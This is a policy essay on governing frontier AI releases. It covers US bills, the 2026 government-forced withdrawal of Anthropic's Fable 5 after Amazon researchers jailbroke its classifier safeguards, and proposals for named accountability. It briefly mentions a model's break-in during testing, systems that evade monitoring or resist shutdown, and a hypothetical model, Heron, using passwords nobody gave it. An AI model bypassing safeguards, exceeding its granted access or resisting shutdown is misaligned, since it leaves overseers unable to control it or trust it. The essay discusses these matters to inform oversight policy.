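The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. The bill would include civil penalties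 and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Including internal deployment matters because a bill that leaves it out can miss the incident that inspired it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

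Dario Amodei has moved from supporting transparency rules to supporting a government veto. In a June essay, he proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added a proposal to place evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the plan would also let regulators block the training of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching safeguards, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

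| Arrangement | Who decides on release | Who else can say "no" | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Company | European Commission, after release | In force |
| SB 53 | Company | No official has a specific power | In force |
| RAISE Act | Company | No official has a specific power | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Company, with outside assessment | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Under revision |
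| MONITOR Act | Company, but only with federal approval | Federal regulator, by withholding approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Company, if the model meets federal standards | Commerce secretary, before release | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's plan | Company, after independent testing | Regulator, over training as well as release | Essay |

The evaluators in Amodei's plan would report what they found, and the government would decide. They would not depend on the company for their careers, which avoids one of Boeing's problems, but they would still depend on it for access. According to thezvi, the companies have so far not given outside evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations for testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company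 Behavior* (2026) raises the questions of who would license the auditors and who would pay them. An auditor whom the developer can replace is in much the same position as the finance chief at Enron who expected the company to find someone else.

Direct government testing would be more independent but needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing an earlier proposal for federal review, argued that such review restrains companies only to the extent that the agency can keep pace with every release. The FAA could not test thousands of aircraft parts itself, but the institute pointed out that there are only about five frontier AI developers, so the government could plausibly test their models itself, perhaps faster than a new industry of private assessors could.

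None of this settles who is responsible for a model that the government has cleared. Amodei wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply, and would hold them responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft appears to go further, since it covers a model's unintended actions even if no one was careless. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would hold individuals responsible, which would make it harder for a company to present a release as a collective decision. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

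### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios article, quotes his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models can't. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 20% for one with $100 million.

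The strength of Sacks's objection depends on whom the rules cover. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that bring in that much and cost more than $100 million to train. Under thresholds like these, a start-up would have few or no duties. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them, but covering those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger. In September, President Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", which is hard to reconcile with the objection that rules would entrench the largest developers.

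Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence for capture. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Amodei's November plan is considerably stricter than the draft as Hashim describes it. Lawmakers can test how far the company has moved by asking it to endorse the sections that let an official stop a release.

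A regulator can also be captured after a good law passes, when it comes to rely on the companies for information and expertise, as the FAA relied on Boeing. This makes Amodei's choice of the FAA as a model less reassuring, although the agency's record before 2018 shows how much a technically competent regulator can achieve.

The SAFE AI draft also has a timing problem. Hashim and his co-authors report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the commerce secretary would get emergency power to halt a model almost immediately. During those 18 months, the secretary could halt a model but would have few of the tests and none of the standards needed to decide when to do so.

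## When a government withdraws a released model

Congress has passed no law that lets an official stop the release of an AI model. In June 2026, however, Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide, three days after releasing them, because the Commerce Department had restricted who could use them under export law. The company and the government disagreed about how dangerous the models were and who was entitled to decide.

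### A review process that did not exist yet

In an order on 2 June, President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of AI models' hacking abilities. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the agencies must create a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to select those partners. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

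Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June, when the agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the process. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way in April.

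A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. If so, officials missed the least disruptive time to object, before anyone was using Fable. No official had the job of answering, so their silence did not mean that anyone had examined the model and found it safe.

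### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The accounts of how the news reached the cabinet come from unnamed sources. Two of them, in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), describe a call on 11 June between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials about something else. Jassy mentioned the jailbreak, and the officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did that day. Axios' sources add that at least five other companies called senior officials. Amazon does not discuss such conversations.

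Accounts of the next day differ on how long Anthropic had to respond and how much officials told it. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reported David Sacks's public statement that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* quotes a Politico account in which Amodei defended the safeguards and argued that a narrow bypass was less risky than a broad one. Sacks and Politico may be describing the same conversation.

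At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. In his log, published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), the last reply came just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message followed a minute later.

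| Date (2026) | What happened | How the public knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary review process | Published order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's announcement |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic's statement, and the letter, which Bloomberg published |
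| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic cuts off all users | Anthropic's statement and Willison's log |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 | Lutnick's second letter and Anthropic |
| 30 June to 1 July | Lutnick lifts the controls and Fable returns | Lutnick and Anthropic |

Lutnick's letter required a licence for foreigners to use the models but did not bar Americans from using them, so the worldwide shutdown was formally Anthropic's decision. The company had about four and a half hours and no nationality checks, so it had little real choice. If the source at Anthropic is right that officials had already demanded the removal of both models, Lutnick probably expected the shutdown, and he bears most of the responsibility for it.

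The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the June order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, but Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, celebrated it, which made the denial harder to believe.

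### What the jailbreak showed

Sacks made most of the government's public case. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set.

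Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. After reviewing the Amazon report, the company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. It added that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it named, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration.

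Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was more sympathetic to the government. In *AISN #75*, it pointed out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people can easily get around the safeguards, the public effectively has the dangerous version. Anthropic answers that it set Fable's classifiers to block a great deal of harmless work as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unblocked some of that work but nothing dangerous.

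A single bypass can't show who is right. Testers would need to know whether the same technique, or one almost as easy, would make Fable do something that weaker models can't. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no such ability. Its comparison is good evidence that Amazon's example was minor, but weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker could have found. Anthropic also had a large financial interest in the result.

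The government has not published its own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a congressional hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his office had done the evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers came to view Fable much more favourably than Lutnick's letter implied.

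An official who has heard only a verbal report may still be right to act first and test afterwards. If a shutdown costs Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, and leaving a seriously flawed model online would do $1 billion of damage a day, withdrawing the model is worthwhile when the chance of a serious flaw is above 5%. Lutnick could reasonably have thought the chance was higher than 5% on the first evening. But once he learned that eight other models could do the same thing, he should have lowered his estimate considerably. Evidence this weak justifies an order lasting a few days much better than one lasting eighteen.

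### The legal power, and the lack of an appeal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

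Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither fit the case well, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of US allies. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on a cloud service is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

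Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess at its contents. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which analyses the letter itself, is more sceptical than Rozenshtein. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released its technology to them.

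The department could answer that a rival could copy the model by distillation, training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But people can also, with great effort, work out a program's source code from its executable version, and the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version in the United States as an export.

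Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. It dropped the case in early July because he had lifted the order, according to Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, so a future commerce secretary could use the same legal theory again, and a company would probably have to keep its model offline while it challenged the order.

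Anthropic could have sued or applied to the Commerce Department for a licence, but it negotiated. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so Lutnick needed fewer people's agreement to impose the restriction than to grant an exception. Making it easier to stop than to proceed is sensible on an aircraft carrier, where a mistaken stop does little harm. The restriction on Anthropic, whether or not it was a mistake, cut off a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

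In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026), a former AI executive who now works on technology policy, proposes a check of the claim within 72 hours, followed by a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the government gave written findings within 30 days. For a narrow jailbreak, the remedy might be only a patch and closer monitoring. His critics worry that companies would capture the agency in charge. He replies that the outcome now depends on which chief executive can call which cabinet secretary.

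### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on 14 June, but talks ended two days later without an agreement. The company then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless coding requests.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to Fable's return, although other agencies had cleared it. Lutnick had signed the restriction alone, but several agencies now seemed to hold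 an informal veto over ending it.

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government tests. Trump's order had made early access voluntary, and Anthropic agreed to it just after its best products returned from a government ban.

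Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easily others could find it or turn it into a real attack. Such a scale would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic were arguing without an agreed test. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on the first measure. The companies writing the scale also sell the models it would be used to judge, so officials would need their own testers to check the scores.

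### What "voluntary" came to mean

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, which it had been showing to officials for about a month. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. On 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited access at the government's request and that this should not become the long-term default.

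CAISI did further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The source said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

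The official was right about the text of Trump's order, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models in an afternoon. Later in July Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. A company can hardly refuse a request backed by that threat. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime".

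The chain of command was informal. The White House said it approved nothing, which contradicts what Altman had told his staff. If one of the first 20 companies had misused GPT-5.6, an investigator would have had to find out which officials gave feedback on each company and what they said.

### Who tests, and what stays secret

| Body | Role | What it can require of a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
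| National Security Agency | Its director decides which models count as "covered" | Nothing under the June order |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Tests models and safeguards | Nothing |
| Treasury and Homeland Security | Helped design the review; Treasury also leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Nothing under the June order |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Administers export controls | A licence for foreign access, if the legal theory of June holds |

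The administration finished the review framework around the beginning of August and showed it to several large companies on 4 August. Forlini's (2026) *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public does not know the thresholds, which models are covered or who the trusted partners are. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* added that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even reveal that it took place. Altman has said that OpenAI submitted Astra and found the process "productive". So the government probably tested the most dangerous model OpenAI had released by then, but outsiders can't learn what it found.

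Semafor's *View* argues that the review mostly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to hide the test questions and the vulnerabilities a model finds, but a much weaker reason to hide the threshold. Developers need to know what they have to meet, and outsiders need to know the threshold to judge whether officials treat a company they dislike the same way as one they favour.

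Smaller developers are at a particular disadvantage because they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the framework.

The testers are also in a weak position. CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a $10 million annual budget, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this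 change could bring CAISI more influence and money. The change also puts the testers closer to the people who bargained with Anthropic in June, which makes it harder to tell technical findings from negotiating positions.

The newest arrangement is September's voluntary accord. In early December, the companies that signed it agreed with officials to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

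### What a withdrawal can't undo

Switching off a model also stops the work that customers are doing with it. Axios reported that on 12 June developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through, and companies rushed to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Legion told the court that it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic used an error message to tell users to switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which helped somewhat with ordinary coding but could not finish a job that depended on Fable's abilities. The more that hospitals, banks or utilities rely on a model, the more dangerous an abrupt withdrawal becomes, and the more reluctant officials will be to order one.

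A developer also doesn't always run the computers that host its model. Customers can reach Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft or directly from Anthropic. When the controls ended, Anthropic set 1 July as the date for restoring access through its own services, but said only that it would restore access through the other three "as quickly as possible". In October, British MPs asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if the intelligence agencies or the UK's AI Security Institute warned them about a dangerous model. *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, TVN24's Polish report of the hearing, says both companies promised to act. Tom Duff Gordon, who leads OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company could halt a model it controlled but did not always control models provided by others. A government that wants a model offline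 quickly may therefore have to contact the cloud companies too.

Lord Booth Smith, representing Anthropic, told the MPs that the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. In June the US government presented evidence, but Anthropic was not convinced. Under such a promise, the company still decides whether to withdraw the model, and the government can only try to persuade it or use a legal power such as Lutnick's.

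Neither persuasion nor Lutnick's power would do much about a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. Export rules may not help either, because they exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review thought that even Fable might qualify, and a model that anyone can download would have a much stronger claim. For these models, a review before release is the government's only real chance to prevent harm. But according to people who spoke to Politico, the White House process concentrates on the leading products of US developers and exempts cheaper AI software. The government is therefore mostly reviewing models that could still be switched off after release.

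## Making a decision traceable to people who could have stopped it

The public doesn't know which officials gave feedback on GPT-5.6's first customers, or who at OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra. Publishing the names would help, but only if those people had enough information and power to refuse.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI should publicly answer three questions. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

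An organization explaining who could have stopped a decision must give a person's name, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop it. "Our safety committee reviews every model" includes none of these, but this answer would be enough: "Since 1 March, Anna Berg has been able to halt any release. Objections have changed 3 of 40 decisions, and she has not yet used or tested her power to halt one."

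Nobody has tried this proposal as a whole, though its parts have track records of varying quality. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with fifty older mechanisms, from the jury to the lever that stops a train when the driver lets go, but they chose these as illustrations and don't claim that they prove anything. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

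### A named decision owner

The best-tested example of named responsibility comes from British banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Its recommendations led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

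The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how it works. A regulator must approve people before they take top posts, such as chief executive or chair of the risk committee. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm draws up a map of who is responsible for what. Firms must also assign certain duties, including whistleblowing and outsourcing, to a named senior manager. Managers break the rules if they fail to take reasonable steps in their own area, so a bad outcome alone does not put them in breach. They may delegate work but must do so with reasonable care, which makes it harder to escape punishment by delegating, as people did in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments.

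The regime applied to a go/no-go decision at TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved to a new computer system over a single weekend. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and some problems lasted for months. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, owned the risk that the move would disrupt the bank, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023). The memo recommending "go" included his signed statement that the main supplier was ready. He relied on a letter from the supplier, which was based on letters from its subcontractors. Some of these stated good intentions rather than reporting finished work. Abarca did not check whether the supplier had examined them critically, and the board's papers did not include the supplier's letter.

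The PRA fined Abarca £81,620. TSB paid £48.65 million to the two regulators, according to the Bank of England. Naming an owner made the failure traceable but did not prevent it, even though Abarca had been willing to delay and had helped to postpone an earlier date.

The surveys are favourable but fairly weak evidence. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA urged caution because the firms were answering their own regulator, and Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample covered less than a tenth of about 1,500 institutions. A separate survey of bank employees found that 66% thought their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, up from 58% in 2016. This survey is more convincing because it asked staff below the top, but it had no comparison group. Hickman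 and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had worked under the regime and found broad agreement that records and accountability had improved, but division about culture.

Regulators have punished few people under the SMCR. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* counted one case, that of Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. Using FCA figures, HSF Kramer (2024) found that since 2022 the FCA had acted against senior managers in two cases and closed 28 without action. Totals depend on what one counts. Macfarlanes, for example, described Abarca's fine as the first it knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes most of the other cases below.

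| Person | Penalty | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jes Staley, Barclays, 2018 | £642,430 | Tried to identify the author of an anonymous complaint |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB, 2023 | £81,620 | Relied too heavily on a supplier's assurances |
| Kristo Käärmann, Wise, 2024 | £350,000 | Did not tell the FCA about a personal tax penalty |
| Jes Staley, 2025 | Fine and ban, which a tribunal upheld | Approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein |
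| Carlos Fuenmayor, BancTrust, 2026 | £99,600, which he is challenging | Did not tell the FCA about action by foreign authorities |

Only Abarca's case concerned a decision to go ahead with a risky operation. Proving that a manager withheld a fact is much easier than proving that he judged a risk badly. According to Linklaters, the FCA is investigating the holders of about one in 5,000 senior manager roles at any time. If the regime has changed behaviour, the approval process and the written list of duties probably contributed more than fear of a fine.

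Ministers now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to remove from statute the yearly certification of less senior staff, which several firms called a formality. Firms could make some senior appointments by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Senior managers would keep the same duties. The riskiest change is to repeal the detailed legal rules on statements of responsibilities, because those documents record who was responsible for what, though the regulators could keep similar rules of their own. The bill was before the House of Lords in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

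Naming the owners of decisions also gives people a reason to avoid being named. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some powerful bankers played down their importance when the rules took effect. An AI company could similarly name a middle manager who would never dare refuse the chief executive.

### A record written before the decision

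Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record of a decision to cover five things: who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The first four would have to be recorded before anyone acts. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. The company could withhold details if it said why and for how long, but could not hide that the record existed.

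A record can fail by omitting the decisions made before release, by listing an objection that nobody saw until after the decision, or, as at TSB, by passing along assurances without the evidence behind them.

Good records clearly help investigators, but there is less evidence that they prevent bad decisions. NASA's booster project formally documented its concerns about the O-rings for years, and the shuttle kept flying. A record has a better chance of changing a decision if someone outside the project reads it in time and can ask for changes.

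### Criteria fixed in advance

Medical researchers register what will count as success before a trial begins, and stock exchanges set in advance the price fall that halts trading. Such criteria become less effective if the people under pressure can relax them. In September 2017, almost a month before its board approved the new plan, the bank TSB announced that it would move its systems in early 2018. The plan relied heavily on testing, but the work soon fell behind, and TSB departed from critical parts of the testing plan to stay on schedule.

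Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a criterion about time. For each new generation of models, a developer would publish how long the models took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a predefined review. It would also publish what must be finished before the next major step. Suppose a model takes 200 days to build and 60 to review, and the review leaves two questions open. If the developer starts training a more capable successor on day 20 of the review, it carries those questions into the new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt".

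The two times don't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. A developer could also manipulate them, for example by starting the building clock late, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to record both. Until there is a supervisor, the developer would have to record them itself.

### Protected dissent

On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. Objectors elsewhere need similar protection and a route to someone who can act. The right to stop work did not help on the Deepwater Horizon because the crew had accepted the wrong explanation of the test. Protection can also fail when the most powerful person in the company tries to identify the objector, which is what Staley was first fined for.

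Under the proposal, the public summary would name the person who overrode an objection but not the objector. On a panel of five, colleagues would easily guess who had objected. A stronger protection is that the objector's pay and promotion must not depend on a decision to go ahead. NASA funds its technical authorities separately for the same reason.

An organisation can also appoint someone to object. For about four centuries the Catholic Church paid a "devil's advocate" to argue against candidates for sainthood. It took away most of the post's power in 1983, and Pope John Paul II then canonised more saints than all the popes of the previous five centuries combined. This is weak evidence for the value of an official objector, since the same reform simplified the rest of the procedure.

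Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. If objections changed none of a company's last fifty decisions, either its proposals were excellent or its objectors had little influence, and the written reasons should help outsiders tell which.

### A stop that someone has used or tested

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving a team in each laboratory the power to halt training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. Today's outside evaluators lack that power. The laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisors. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The chief executive could not dismiss the person with the power to halt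 work.

A company could defeat this by writing the list so that no real decision fell under it. Supervisors may also be too reluctant to use their power. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

A count of how often people have stopped a decision is hard to interpret. By late 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior post, but firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, perhaps in some cases because they expected a refusal. An outsider can't tell from the lack of rejections whether the power works as a deterrent or nobody dares to use it. A drill gives better evidence. For example, a company that claims it can withdraw a model within an hour can switch it off for a group of test accounts while an outsider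 times it.

The developers could set up such a team by contract without waiting for a law, but a contract binds only those who sign it. A laboratory facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work abroad. The stops would also put the first signatory at a disadvantage, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would activate them only after a set number of laboratories had signed. They think lasting oversight needs legislation. Vellante (2026) points out in *The AI control gap* that the White House accord of September created no public authority with mandatory access or penalties. Even a supervisor with legal powers could not stop a system that evades monitoring or resists shutdown.

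### A release record, filled in

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron. Maria Lind, the chief executive, is the decision owner. Five reviewers advise her, and none has a veto. She set the criteria on 1 March, before testing began. The reviewers answered in writing on 3 May without seeing one another's answers.

| Reviewer | Area | Answer and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adeyemi | Cyberattacks | Go. Heron helped with 12 of 400 attack requests (3%). The limit was 5%. |
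| Brandt | Biological weapons | Go. Outside experts got no more help than from older models, which was the criterion. |
| Castro | Behaviour as an agent | **Objection.** In 2 of 300 tests, Heron used a password that nobody had given it. The limit was zero. |
| Dunne | Security of the weights | Go. Outside testers failed to reach them in the ten days allowed. |
| Eriksen | Harm to users | Go. Heron met the limits, but there were few tests in languages other than English. |

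The rest of the record reads as follows.

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Release Heron to paying customers on 10 May, on the company's own servers. Keep the weights private. |
| Castro's advice | Wait four weeks, find the cause and run 3,000 more tests. |
| Lind's override, 6 May | "Both failures happened when Heron could run commands on a computer. Customers will not get that tool. I accept the risk that Heron misuses passwords through other tools, which we have tested less." |
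| Time to build and to check | 180 days to build. An outside team took 45 days to check and left one question open: why Heron used the passwords. |
| Review date | 7 June. The approval lapses then unless Lind renews it in writing. |
| Withdrawal trigger | One confirmed case in which Heron uses a password or account that nobody gave it. |
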